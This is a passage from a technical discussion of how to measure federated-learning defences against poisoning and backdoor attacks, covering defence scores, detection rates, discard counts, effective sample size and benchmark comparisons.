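When neither defence dominates, a single score can rank them only by deciding how much accuracy a reduction in attack success is worth. The Defense Effectiveness Rating, which *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses, makes that decision silently:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{Acc}}) + 1}{2}.$$

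$\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in the attack success rate and $\Delta_{\text{Acc}}$ the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. One point of attack success counts the same as one point of clean accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5.

The FLAME model that guessed at random shows the problem. Without a defence, accuracy was 87.32% and the attack succeeded 86.3% of the time. FLAME reduced these to 10% and 0%, so its rating is

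$$\frac{0.863 - 0.773 + 1}{2} = 0.54,$$

which is better than doing nothing. The formula also treats any rise in attack success as zero. In the DROP study the median raised it from 85.5% to 95.3%, and still rates 0.50.

The rating uses a different reference accuracy from the clean accuracy drop. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) explains that the rating measures both falls from the backdoored model, so its reference accuracy is $P$. This is harmless if $P$ is close to $U$, but if the backdoored model is poorly trained, a defence can appear to reduce accuracy less than it does. *TARE* (2026) reports that this bias affects published ratings, and compares each defended model with a never-poisoned counterpart given the same defence.

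An explicit exchange rate is easier to argue about. Let $w$ be the number of points of clean accuracy that an operator would give up to lower the attack success rate by one point. The score to minimise is then

$$(U - P_D) + w \times \text{attack success rate}.$$

In the DROP study's main comparison, DROP lowers accuracy by 11.5 points and attack success by 84.2 points. It therefore beats having no defence if $w$, the weight given to a point of attack success relative to a point of accuracy, is above 11.5/84.2, or about 0.14. The Defense Effectiveness Rating in effect sets $w$ to 1.

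A sensible value of $w$ depends on how often triggers appear in use and how much harm they do. If a share $q$ of inputs carries the trigger, and an error on one of them is $h$ times as harmful as an ordinary error, then $w$ is roughly $qh$ when $q$ is small. If one input in 10,000 carries the trigger, DROP is worth using only if a triggered error is at least 1,400 times as harmful as an ordinary one. That could be true of a face-recognition lock but is unlikely for an app that sorts holiday photos. If attackers target only one training run in ten, the threshold rises to about 14,000, because DROP lowers accuracy in every run, attacked or not.

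## Reading detection rates beside the drop

When a defence rejects whole clients, researchers often also count how many malicious clients it catches and how many honest ones it wrongly flags. This is easy in a simulation, because the experimenter knows which clients are malicious. Detection rates help to explain a clean accuracy drop, but they don't determine it.

### Four outcomes

A confusion matrix counts the possible outcomes. In this invented round, 20 of 100 clients are malicious.

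| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) |
| Honest clients | 8 (false positives) | 72 (true negatives) |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of malicious clients that the defence flags, here 16/20 or 80%. The false negative rate is the share of malicious clients that it misses, 4/20 or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it flags, 8/80 or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged clients that are malicious, 16/24 or 67%. Detection accuracy is the share of all clients that the defence classifies correctly, 88/100 or 88%.

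Detection accuracy is easy to misread. A defence that flags nobody is right about all 80 honest clients, so it scores 80%, only 8 points below the filter in the table. In general, if a share $M$ of clients is malicious,

$$\text{detection accuracy} = 1 - M \times \text{FNR} - (1-M) \times \text{FPR},$$

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. If only 1% of clients are malicious, the filter in the table scores 89.9% and flagging nobody scores 99%. The filter's precision also falls, from 67% to 7.5%, because nearly everyone it flags is now honest. The average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (one minus the false positive rate) avoids the trap. It is 85% for the filter and 50% for flagging nobody, whatever the share of attackers.

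A filter can miss every attacker and still have a detection accuracy of 70%, as one published result shows. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven existing filters and two of their own with 30% of clients malicious. In one test on STL-10, a set of colour photos, some attackers ran an untargeted attack and others a backdoor. FLDetector had a detection accuracy of 70%, with one error rate at 100% and the other at 0%. It must have missed every attacker and flagged no honest client, because the opposite errors would give an accuracy of 30%.

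However, their table lists the 100% as the false positive rate. Other rows have the same problem, and the detection accuracies match the error rates only if the false positive and false negative columns are swapped. Swapping them reverses some of the study's conclusions. For example, Dou and colleagues say that DeepSight, another filter, wrongly flagged many honest clients on CIFAR-10, citing a false positive rate of 45%. The arithmetic implies that it missed 45% of the attackers and flagged 16% of the honest clients. The error rates quoted from their study below are corrected.

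### Counting by round or over the whole run

Dou and colleagues judge every client separately in each round and average the detection rates over all rounds. When a defence flags a client, the server ignores that client's update for that round only. They chose this per-round approach because a malicious client may attack in only some rounds, and because permanent removal could exclude honest clients.

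The share of honest clients that a filter flags can be very different when counted per round and over the whole run. If a filter flags 5% of honest clients at random in each of 50 rounds, an honest client has a 92% chance of being flagged at least once. If flagged clients are excluded only for that round, each honest client still contributes 95% of the time and the model's accuracy hardly drops. But if the first flag means a permanent ban, the federation loses almost all of its honest clients by the end.

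An average rate also doesn't show which clients are affected. A filter that flags the same 5% of honest clients every round has the same false positive rate as one that flags a different 5% each round, but with the first filter the model never learns from the flagged clients. Similarly, a 10% false negative rate could mean that the filter misses each attacker in one round out of ten, or that it misses the same tenth of the attackers every round. An experimenter should therefore report how often the filter flagged each client over the whole run, as well as the average per round.

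Detection rates are also ambiguous when a malicious client behaves honestly for a round. If the defence keeps that client's update, the experimenter can count it as either a missed attacker or a harmless update. Dou and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by making their attackers attack in every round.

### The defence pass rate

In *Fabricated Flips*, Huang and colleagues count updates instead of clients. Their defence pass rate is the share of malicious updates that get past the defence, so it is a false negative rate pooled over the rounds. When malicious clients sent models with random parameters, only 2.6% of these updates passed Multi-Krum on Fashion-MNIST and 6.6% on CIFAR-10. The rates for Bulyan were 3.3% and zero. Their main attack, which roughly halved accuracy under Multi-Krum, got past every defence they considered in at least half of cases on CIFAR-10.

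A pass rate does not measure how a defence treats honest clients, and the same rate can mean different things under different rules. Suppose two of ten clients are malicious. If Krum, which keeps a single update, picks a malicious one every round, the pass rate is 50%, but the attackers supply the entire aggregate. If Multi-Krum keeps eight updates and one of them is malicious, the pass rate is also 50%, but the attackers supply an eighth of the average. The malicious share of the aggregate is more useful to report beside the drop.

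Some rules have no detection rate because they don't classify individual clients as malicious or benign. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean may use only part of a client's update, and clipping keeps every client. Bulyan is a mixed case because an update can pass its selection step and then have most of its values trimmed.

A detection rate for a defence that reweights clients requires a cut-off for how low a weight must be to count as a flag. If only a weight of zero counts, a client with a weight of one in a million counts as kept. Dou and colleagues report detection rates for FLTrust, which reweights clients, but only the accuracy of the final model for the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. The clean accuracy drop allows a comparison across all four rules.

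### What a missed attacker costs

The harm from a missed attacker depends on what it sends. In the STL-10 test above, FLDetector missed every attacker and the model reached 50% accuracy. SafeFL-CL, one of the two filters that Dou and colleagues propose, builds a small synthetic dataset from the history of the global model and keeps the largest group of clients with similar errors on it. It caught every attacker and the model reached 52%, so if both figures are right, perfect detection raised accuracy by 2 points. On CIFAR-10, against the same mixture of attacks, FLDetector missed only a third of the attackers, but its model reached 65% accuracy against 83% for SafeFL-CL.

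At the other extreme, Ben Ghali and colleagues assume that one untargeted attacker who gets through in one round is enough to destroy the model, so they count a defence as successful only if its recall is 100%. In their experiments, 30 of 100 clients are malicious and half of all clients take part in each round, which makes about 750 malicious updates in 50 rounds. A filter that missed 1% of them at random would let through seven or eight and have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of catching them all, so 99% recall is close to useless against such an attack. The assumption is reasonable for very damaging updates that go straight into a plain average, but too pessimistic if the server also clips them.

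It also matters which clients are malicious. Parsa and colleagues divided their data among 200 clients in ten groups, one for each class. An example went to its own class's group with probability $q$, and otherwise to one of the other nine. With 30% of clients malicious, they made three whole groups malicious, so the attackers held a share

$$q + 2 \times \frac{1-q}{9}$$

of the training examples in each of those three classes. This is 92% at $q = 0.9$. If the same number of attackers were spread evenly over the groups, they would hold 30% of every class. Parsa and colleagues found that plain averaging lost significantly more accuracy when the attackers were concentrated. The false negative rate is 100% in both cases, since plain averaging flags nobody.

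A perfect filter would remove all 60 concentrated attackers and leave only 8% of the examples in three classes. Detection rates do not measure this loss, which is part of $U - H$.

### What a false alarm costs

False positives do little harm when other clients have similar data. In Dou and colleagues' tests without an attack, FLDetector flagged 48% of honest clients on MNIST, and the model still reached 96% accuracy, compared with 98% for SafeFL-CL, which flagged none. The clients came in groups with similar data, so a group usually still had members left after a false alarm. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, FLDetector flagged 35% of honest clients and the model reached 77%, compared with 84% for SafeFL-CL. In the wildlife example, by contrast, falsely flagging station C alone removes every lynx photo.

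Ben Ghali and colleagues designed FL-CLEANER to avoid false alarms. It sorts clients by error score and accepts them from the lowest up until it reaches a gap wider than 30% of the range of scores. Ten honest clients with scores of 1 through 10 have a range of 9, so the limit is 2.7 and the filter keeps them all. If the top three turn malicious and each score 50, the limit is 14.7, so the filter stops at the gap between 7 and 50 and rejects those three. In the tests with no attack, FL-CLEANER flagged less than 1% of honest clients. The method relies on a clear gap, so it should do worse when attackers and unusual honest clients have similar scores.

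Ben Ghali and colleagues also attribute the poor accuracy of rival defences to false alarms, which block too many honest clients. In their test of a distributed backdoor on MNIST, FLAME reduced attack success to zero, but the model's accuracy was 9.8%, no better than guessing. Their explanation may be right, but FLAME also clips the updates it keeps, which could lower accuracy too. Its results also vary widely between studies. Against a distributed backdoor on the same dataset, Dou and colleagues report that FLAME wrongly flagged 17% of honest clients and reached 95% accuracy. One could test the explanation by turning off the clipping and checking whether accuracy recovers.

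### When the list of attackers is wrong

FLDetector's performance depends heavily on the attack. Khan and colleagues found that its false negative rate was often near 1 under an attack adapted to it, and that on FEMNIST it flagged no clients. With 20% of clients malicious, their usual setting, flagging no one gives a detection accuracy of 80%. Dou and colleagues tested FLDetector on FEMNIST with a different attack and 30% of clients malicious. It missed 16% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 17% of the honest clients, for a detection accuracy of 83%. The two detection accuracies are almost the same, although FLDetector caught none of the attackers in the first case and most of them in the second.

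Detection errors also affect FedRecover's repairs. Khan and colleagues tested it on FEMNIST using a list of attackers with false negative and false positive rates of 0.3 each. Accuracy was 82% without an attack, 66% after the attack and 67% after the repair. FedRecover thus recovered 1 of the 16 points lost, a gain that could be noise.

This is good evidence that FedRecover is not worth running with a list this bad. It doesn't show which error was responsible. The missed attackers may have kept poisoning the model, or losing 30% of the honest clients may have hurt the repair. FedRecover's own estimates may also have been poor, since it fell short on FEMNIST even without an attack.

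Changing one error at a time would separate these explanations. The experimenter could repeat the repair with a perfect list, with a list whose only errors are missing attackers, and with one whose only errors are honest clients wrongly included. If the perfect list restored accuracy to 80% and the list with attackers missing gave 68%, the missed attackers would be the main problem. If the perfect list gave only 70%, better detection would hardly help. Training from scratch with the same faulty list would show how much of the shortfall comes from FedRecover's estimates.

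### How closely the measures move together

Dou and colleagues report both detection and model accuracy, so their results allow a rough test. The table covers the seven existing filters on CIFAR-10 under what they call an adaptive attack. They report no run with plain averaging, but SafeFL-CL averages the updates it keeps and flagged no clients when there was no attack, so its 84% accuracy in that run can serve as $U$.

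| Defence | Attackers missed | Honest clients flagged | Detection accuracy | Clean accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqFed | 27% | 14% | 82% | 5 |
| FedREDefense | 10% | 17% | 85% | 6 |
| FLDetector | 20% | 13% | 85% | 19 |
| DeepSight | 29% | 20% | 77% | 22 |
| FLTrust | 37% | 27% | 70% | 22 |
| FLAME | 34% | 18% | 77% | 25 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 45% | 22% | 71% | 36 |

Defences with better detection tend to have a smaller drop. The correlation between detection accuracy and the drop is −0.74, so detection accuracy accounts for a little over half of the variation in the drop. With only seven defences, though, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.96 to just above zero.

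The exceptions are large. For example, FLDetector had lower error rates than FreqFed on both measures, but its accuracy drop was almost four times as big. Perhaps FLDetector missed the attackers who did the most damage, or missed attackers at a worse time. Error rates averaged over 1,500 rounds would hide either problem. The two defences may also process the updates they keep in different ways, and some of the gap could come from variation between runs.

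Detection accuracy can also rank defences wrongly because it counts both kinds of error equally. Under the mixture of attacks on CIFAR-10, FLAME missed 4% of attackers and flagged 25% of honest clients, while FLDetector missed 33% and flagged 4%. FLDetector had the higher detection accuracy, 87% against 81%, because most clients are honest and it flagged few of them. But its clean accuracy drop was 19 points, compared with 5 for FLAME. In this test, missing an attacker seems to have been much more harmful than flagging an honest client.

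The swapped columns are one reason to treat these figures with some caution, and the results for SafeFL-ML, the second filter Dou and colleagues propose, are another. SafeFL-ML flags every client whose error is above the median, so it flags half of all clients in every round. With 30% of clients malicious, at least 20 of every 100 decisions must be false alarms, so detection accuracy cannot exceed 80%. Dou and colleagues report 90% on CIFAR-10 under one untargeted attack, and 94% with no attack, where it should be about 50%. Either they counted detections differently or they ran a different rule from the one they describe.

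Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW, their defence with learned weights, under a limit: it could use no more clients than there were honest ones. Each missed attacker therefore took an honest client's place. With 80 of 200 clients malicious, missing 8 attackers means excluding at least 8 honest clients, so at least 16 clients are misclassified and detection accuracy is at most 92%. Because missed attackers and excluded honest clients increase together, it is hard to tell which causes a drop in clean accuracy.

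In a small test on MNIST with ten clients, four of them malicious, FedLAW cut the attackers' weights immediately when they flipped labels or reversed their gradients, and gradually when they planted a backdoor or combined two attacks. In larger tests on CIFAR-10 with 40% of clients malicious, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy against flipped labels, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the best rival. Against reversed gradients, on more uneven data, it reached 59.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best rival. Good detection probably contributed to these leads, but FedLAW also adjusts the weights of the honest clients it keeps, which could raise accuracy even if it detected no more attackers than its rivals.

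### Splitting the drop by type of error

For a filter that averages the clients it keeps, the extra run on only the honest clients kept under attack gives a more direct answer than a correlation. If $K$ is the clean test accuracy of that run, and $H$ is again the accuracy from training on all the honest clients, then

$$U - P_D = (U - H) + (H - K) + (K - P_D).$$

$U - H$ is the drop in accuracy from losing the attackers' data, $H - K$ is the drop from false alarms, and $K - P_D$ is the drop from attackers that the filter missed. The split is approximate because the model in the run for $K$ develops differently, so its clients would send different updates from those the filter judged.

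Suppose $U$ is 90%, $H$ is 88%, $K$ is 87% and $P_D$ is 80%. False alarms lower accuracy by 1 point and missed attackers lower it by 7, so a stricter filter is worth trying even if it flags more honest clients and its detection accuracy falls. If $K$ were 81% instead, false alarms would lower accuracy by 7 points and missed attackers by 1, and the filter should be more lenient.

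## Counting the clients discarded in each round

Making a filter stricter means discarding more clients. The discard count is the number of client updates that the server leaves out of the aggregate in one round. If $n$ clients take part and $m$ of them are malicious, a filter with true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR discards on average

$$d = \text{TPR} \times m + \text{FPR} \times (n - m)$$

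clients. The first term counts attackers and the second counts honest clients. The server can log the total without knowing who is malicious, so an operator can track it in a real federation, where the detection rates are unknown.

### Equal counts, different filters

The total alone says little about how well a filter works. These two invented filters face the same 100 clients, 20 of them malicious:

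| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| False positive rate | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Attackers discarded | 18 | 10 |
| Honest clients discarded | 8 | 16 |
| Discard count | 26 | 26 |
| Attackers kept | 2 | 10 |
| Malicious share of the clients kept | 2.7% | 13.5% |

Both servers average 74 updates, but the attackers' share of the average is five times as large with filter B. Since there are only 20 attackers, at least 6 of the 26 discarded clients must be honest, but the number of attackers kept could be anything from 0 to 20.

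A defence that discards as many clients as there are attackers can look as if it detected them perfectly, even when some of the discarded clients are benign. Khan and colleagues report FLDetector's false positive and false negative rates under the attack they adapted to it. The table converts these rates into average counts for their usual setup of 100 clients, 20 of them malicious.

| Dataset and training method | Attackers discarded | Honest clients discarded | Discard count |
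|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FedSGD | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| MNIST, federated averaging | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FedSGD | 14 | 49.6 | 63.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, federated averaging | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD | 13.4 | 28 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-10, federated averaging | 6.6 | 13.6 | 20.2 |

In the last row, FLDetector discards about 20 clients, which is the right number, but two-thirds of them are honest. On MNIST with FedSGD, it discards 36 clients, none of them attackers. These mistakes last because the server removes the clients FLDetector finds suspicious and restarts training.

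### Fixed and adaptive rules

Some rules discard the same number of updates in every round, whatever the clients send. Others decide each time. For a federation of 50 clients, with the server expecting 10 attackers and facing 10, the fixed rules and clipping give:

| Rule | Updates kept | Updates discarded | Honest clients discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 49 | 39 or 40 |
| Multi-Krum, original limit | 27 | 23 | 13 to 23 |
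| Multi-Krum, keeping $n - m$ | 40 | 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Trimmed mean | parts of most | 20 of 50 values at each position | does not apply |
| Clipping | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Multi-Krum appears twice because its name covers more than one rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues let it select $c$ updates as long as $n - c > 2m + 2$. Here that means $50 - c > 22$, so the server keeps at most 27 updates and discards at least 13 honest clients even if it catches every attacker. The 2017 preprint by Blanchard and colleagues gives the same condition in different letters. Each repetition of Krum has one update fewer to choose from, and Krum's guarantee requires more than $2m + 2$, so the server has to stop before too few remain. (The condition is one stricter than necessary, since 23 updates would still be left when the server came to choose a 28th.)

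The preprint also mentions a simpler version, in which the server scores all the updates once and keeps those with the lowest scores, but leaves open whether it is safe. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, prove that it is robust for any number kept up to $n - m$, which is 40 in this example. They measure robustness by the coefficient

$$\kappa^* = \sup \frac{\lVert A(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n) - \bar\Delta_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert \Delta_i - \bar\Delta_S \rVert^2},$$

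where $A$ is the aggregation rule, $S$ is a set of $n - m$ updates that might be the honest ones, and $\bar\Delta_S$ is their average. The supremum covers all possible updates and all such sets. The coefficient is therefore the worst squared error of the rule, relative to how much honest clients differ.

For 50 clients and 10 attackers, their proofs bound the coefficient between 1.5 and 7.8 for Krum and between 1.3 and 4.4 for keeping 40 updates. For keeping 27, the upper bound is 7.0. The ranges for Krum and keeping 40 overlap, so the proofs do not establish that keeping 40 is safer than Krum, but they remove the main theoretical reason for discarding 13 honest clients as a precaution.

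In practice, the number of updates kept may be neither 27 nor 40. The Multi-Krum implementation in Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, lets the user choose this number, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary Krum (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*). A paper that reports results for "Multi-Krum" should therefore state the number used.

When a defence discards a fixed number of clients each round, its true and false positive rates depend on each other. If Multi-Krum discards 23 of 50 clients and catches all 10 attackers, its false positive rate is 13/40, or 32.5%. If nobody attacks, it still discards 23 clients and the rate is 46%. The number of discarded clients therefore doesn't indicate whether an attack is under way. The same is true of SafeFL-ML, which always flags half of the clients.

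With an adaptive rule, a jump in the count can be a warning sign. If a filter that normally discards two clients a round discards twelve, an attack may have begun, or a group of honest clients with unusual data may have joined.

The operator of a fixed rule has to guess $m$. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that a rule with a guarantee against a given number of attackers has at least the same guarantee against fewer, so a server that guesses too high keeps its protection but may give up a better guarantee. Under Bareilles and colleagues' formula, a server that prepares for 10 attackers and faces 4 has a bound of 4.4. If it had prepared for 4 and kept 46 updates, the bound would have been 2.3, and it would have discarded 6 fewer honest clients.

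The trimmed mean discards values instead of clients, so an experimenter can calculate what share of each client's values the server used. The average share here is 60%, so a client at 10% was nearly discarded. For clipping, the equivalent measure is how much the server shrank each update. An update four times as long as the threshold is cut to a quarter of its length, but the client still counts as kept.

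### Weights instead of discards

Reweighting defences pose a similar problem. Besides FLTrust, Khan and colleagues describe Sageflow and SmartFL. In Sageflow, the server bases each model's weight on its loss on a small dataset. In SmartFL, the server finds the weights by solving an optimisation problem with one unknown per client. Under all three defences, the server can almost discard a client by giving it a tiny weight.

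Survey statisticians have a measure for this, the effective sample size, which works equally well for clients. If the weights $w_k$ add up to 1, the effective number of clients is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

The reasoning is the same as for the noise from averaging fewer updates. If clients' errors are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average has error variance $\sigma^2 \sum_k w_k^2$, the same as a plain average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ clients. Equal weights on $m$ clients give an effective number of $m$, so Krum, which keeps one client's update, has an effective number of 1.

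Suppose that a server gives 10 of 100 clients a trust score of 1 and the other 90 a score of 0.01. After dividing by the total of 10.9, no weight is zero and the discard count is zero. The effective number of clients is

$$\frac{(10 \times 1 + 90 \times 0.01)^2}{10 \times 1^2 + 90 \times 0.01^2} = \frac{118.81}{10.009} \approx 11.9,$$

so the aggregate is about as noisy as if the server had discarded 88 clients.

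Plain averaging can also have an effective number below $n$, because it gives more weight to clients with more data. Weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, for example, give 2.7. The fair baseline for a defence is therefore the effective number under plain averaging in the same round. The effective number also doesn't depend on which clients hold the weight. If the ten trusted clients above were all attackers, they would supply 92% of the aggregate and $n_{\text{eff}}$ would still be 11.9.

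### When the server samples clients

So far $m$ has been the same in every round. In cross-device training the server picks clients at random, so the number of attackers varies between rounds, and the discard count varies with it.

Take a large federation in which 40% of clients are malicious and the server picks 20 per round. The sample contains 8 attackers on average, but the actual number $X$ follows a binomial distribution:

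$$P(X > 10) = \sum_{k=11}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.4^k\, 0.6^{20-k} \approx 0.13.$$

The attackers are a majority in about one round out of eight. Over 50 rounds, the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 900. Many rules lose their guarantee before attackers reach a majority. Krum requires $n > 2m + 2$, so with 20 clients it tolerates at most 8 attackers, and 40% of rounds have more than 8.

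The discard count also varies when the filter's error rates stay the same, because the number of attackers drawn changes from round to round. With filter A's rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the average count is 5.2 in a round with 4 attackers and 11.6 in a round with 12. About 96% of rounds have between 4 and 12 attackers. A count that doubles from one round to the next may therefore be due only to which clients were drawn, and an operator should look at averages over many rounds before suspecting a new attack.

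Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, work out how many clients a server should sample to avoid a malicious majority in every one of $T$ rounds. If a share $M$ of the federation is malicious and the server wants to succeed with probability $p$, it is enough to sample

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln\bigl(4T/(1-p)\bigr)}{D(1/2,\, M)} \right\rceil + 2$$

clients, where $D(1/2, M) = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1}{2M} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1}{2(1-M)}$ measures how far $M$ is from one half. For 500 rounds and a 99% chance of success, the formula gives 26 clients when 10% are malicious, 57 when 20% are, and 601 when 40% are. If the federation is smaller than the answer, the server samples everyone.

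They also trained a model on FEMNIST with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, for 500 rounds. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. The formula requires at least 57, which is cautious in this case. This is unsurprising, since the condition is meant to be sufficient, not exact.

A fixed rule must tolerate the worst round, so it discards many honest clients in an ordinary one. In another FEMNIST test, 15 of the 150 clients were malicious and the server sampled 26 per round. An average sample contained 2.6 attackers, but Allouah and colleagues set the rule to tolerate 11. A filter that discarded 11 whole clients each time would remove at least 8.4 honest clients in an average round, more than a third of the honest clients present. They used the trimmed mean, which drops 22 of the 26 values at each position and averages the remaining 4. To lose less information,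 they first replaced each update with an average of the updates closest to it, so that the four remaining values still reflected many clients.

Sampling more clients per round brings the share of attackers in the worst round closer to the average, so the server can be set to tolerate a smaller share, but this benefit levels off. Allouah and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 clients, about 20% of them malicious, sampling a fifth of all clients is enough to bring the guaranteed error within a constant factor of the best possible.

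### Whose updates are missing

A discard count counts every honest client equally, but some are much harder to replace than others. *Keep It Simple* (2023), a study of unreliable clients, reports that accuracy fell by less than 5% when either of two particular clients dropped out. It found that the effect of losing a client depended on how much data the client had and how many classes that data covered.

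When filters discard honest clients, they tend to discard those with unusual data, so a small drop in overall accuracy can hide a large drop for a few clients, as with the lynx photos. Allouah and colleagues warn that filtering out outliers may discard minority perspectives.

Only two of the 50 defence papers surveyed by Khan and colleagues report accuracy for individual clients. Khan and colleagues measured it for the trimmed mean on FEMNIST and found that clients' accuracy varied widely around the global model's, with and without an attack. Under attack, most clients fell below the global accuracy. Global accuracy can exceed most clients' accuracy if clients with more test examples do better, because they count for more in the total.

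They also looked at individual classes on CIFAR-10, again with the trimmed mean. They trained one model on the standard dataset and another on an uneven version, with 90% of the images removed from every class but one. The last row of the table can be calculated from their other figures.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Standard, no attack | Standard, attack | Uneven, no attack | Uneven, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
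| All test images | 70.8% | 42.7% | 68% | 48% |
| Average of the ten classes | 70.8% | 42.7% | 52% | 27% |
| The class left intact | 75.8% | 17.3% | 86.2% | 64.3% |
| Average of the other nine | 70% | 45% | 48% | 23% |

The attack lowered accuracy across all test images by 20 points on the uneven data and 28 on the standard data. But the model trained on the uneven data recognised the nine rarer classes only 23% of the time, half as often as the model trained on the standard data. Its overall accuracy stayed high because the common class made up so much of the uneven test set. Even on the standard data, accuracy on one class fell by 58.5 points, far more than the overall drop.

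These results are good evidence that an average can hide severe losses, but they do not show that discarding caused those losses. Every model in the table used the trimmed mean, and the rarer classes would have had lower accuracy under any rule because they had a tenth of the training images. An experimenter would have to compare $U$ and $U_D$ class by class and check whether the clients that lost the most accuracy were also the ones the server discarded most often.

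### Discarding at random as a control

A defence that discards clients can lower accuracy by leaving too few updates or by leaving out the wrong ones. One way to separate the two would be to train again without an attack and have the server discard the same number of clients in each round, chosen at random. This is a suggestion and not established practice. If $R$ is the clean test accuracy of that run, then

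$$U - U_D = (U - R) + (R - U_D).$$

$U - R$ is the loss from using fewer updates, and $R - U_D$ is the loss from the filter's choice of clients.

Suppose $U$ is 90% and $U_D$ is 84%. If $R$ is 89%, the filter's choice of which clients to discard accounts for 5 of the 6 points lost, and it is probably discarding clients whose data the model needs. If $R$ is 84.5%, almost any filter that discarded as many clients would do as badly, and the operator should sample more clients or discard fewer. For Krum, the control is a server that uses one random client's update per round. This control would show how much of Krum's 39.7-point drop in the 2021 comparison came from using only one update.

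Some evidence suggests that clients can be discarded at random with little loss of accuracy. In *Keep It Simple*, cutting participation by 75% at random reduced accuracy by less than 15%. On that data, a filter that lost as much accuracy while removing a much smaller share of clients would be suspect, although a harder dataset might give a different result.

The control must exclude clients for as long as the defence does. If a filter selects clients afresh each round, the server should draw a new random set to discard each round. For a defence such as FLDetector, which removes clients permanently, the server should remove one random set at the same point in training and never readmit it. Otherwise, every client would eventually contribute to the control run, and $R$ would be too high. Both cases need several random draws, because a single draw may happen to remove the only client with a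 rare class.

The same control is useful under attack, where it shows what the filter achieves beyond chance. Discarding $d$ of $n$ clients at random removes $dm/n$ attackers on average. A filter with the same count removes

$$\frac{m(n-m)}{n}\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

more than that. Random discarding would catch 5.2 of the 20 attackers in the example with two filters. Filter A catches 12.8 more than this, while filter B catches only 4.8 more, so much of what looks like detection by filter B is luck.

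Khan and colleagues came close to such a comparison when they tested FedRecover with faulty lists of attackers. They used 300 clients on FEMNIST, 60 of them malicious, and set the false positive and false negative rates equal. The counts below are calculated from these rates.

| Both error rates | Clients discarded | Attackers kept | Malicious share of the clients kept | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
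| 0 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 71% or 74% |
| 0.3 | 114 | 18 | 9.7% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 30 | 20% | below 66% for every client |

The study reports the two figures in the first row separately. Accuracy was 66% before the repair and 82% without an attack. Even with a correct list, the repaired model was 8 to 11 points below its accuracy without an attack, so FedRecover's estimates probably did more harm than a 0.3 error rate in the list. Starting with 20 rounds of exact client updates instead of 10 raised the 67% accuracy to 70%.

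At a rate of 0.5, the list is no better than tossing a coin for each client. It discards half of the federation, but the malicious share stays at 20%, and the repair failed. At 0.3, the list is much better than chance, since discarding 114 random clients would leave about 37 attackers instead of 18. Repairing the model with a random list of 114 clients would show how much that difference affects accuracy.

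## Scoring published defences side by side

FLPoison, the benchmark Zhang and colleagues built for *SoK*, is an obvious place to apply the four-run comparison. It covers 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training methods and two ways of dividing the data, for a total of 2,040 combinations.

However, the tables Zhang and colleagues published give only each defence's accuracy averaged over the attacks and each attack's effect averaged over the defences. They omit $U_D$ for each defence and $P_D$ for each defence under each attack, so anyone who wants to calculate a defence cost or a residual attack effect would have to rerun the code.

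The averages show how a defence compares with plain averaging. They are CIFAR-10 accuracies averaged over untargeted attacks. "Uneven" means a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.5$. Zhang and colleagues call the second training method FedOpt, but with their settings it is the same as federated averaging with equal weights.

| Aggregation rule | FedSGD, similar clients | FedSGD, uneven | Federated averaging, similar clients | Federated averaging, uneven |
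|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 57.4% | 51.1% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 71.4% | 61.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 62.6% | 56.1% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 65.8% | 43.9% | 73.7% | 57.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 67.1% | 46.0% | 73.6% | 71.5% |
| FLTrust | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 70.8% |

Krum is the best of the six rules in the third column and the worst in the second, where it is 7 points below plain averaging. Eight of the 16 defences that ran in that setting, including Krum, did worse than plain averaging. Without $U_D$, we can't tell whether they failed to stop the attacks or would have done badly even without them. The learning rate may also have contributed, because Zhang and colleagues lowered it for some defences that converged slowly on uneven data.

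In at least some settings, the average for each defence also seems to include the run without an attack. On MNIST with FedSGD and similar clients, the per-defence figures average 77.9%. The per-attack figures have the same average if the unattacked run counts as a ninth attack, but average 75.5% if it doesn't. Including that run makes every defence look a little better than it was under attack.

The ranking changes again for backdoors. Across the four CIFAR-10 settings, targeted attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time against Krum and 54.5% against the median.

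### An attack that can cancel itself out

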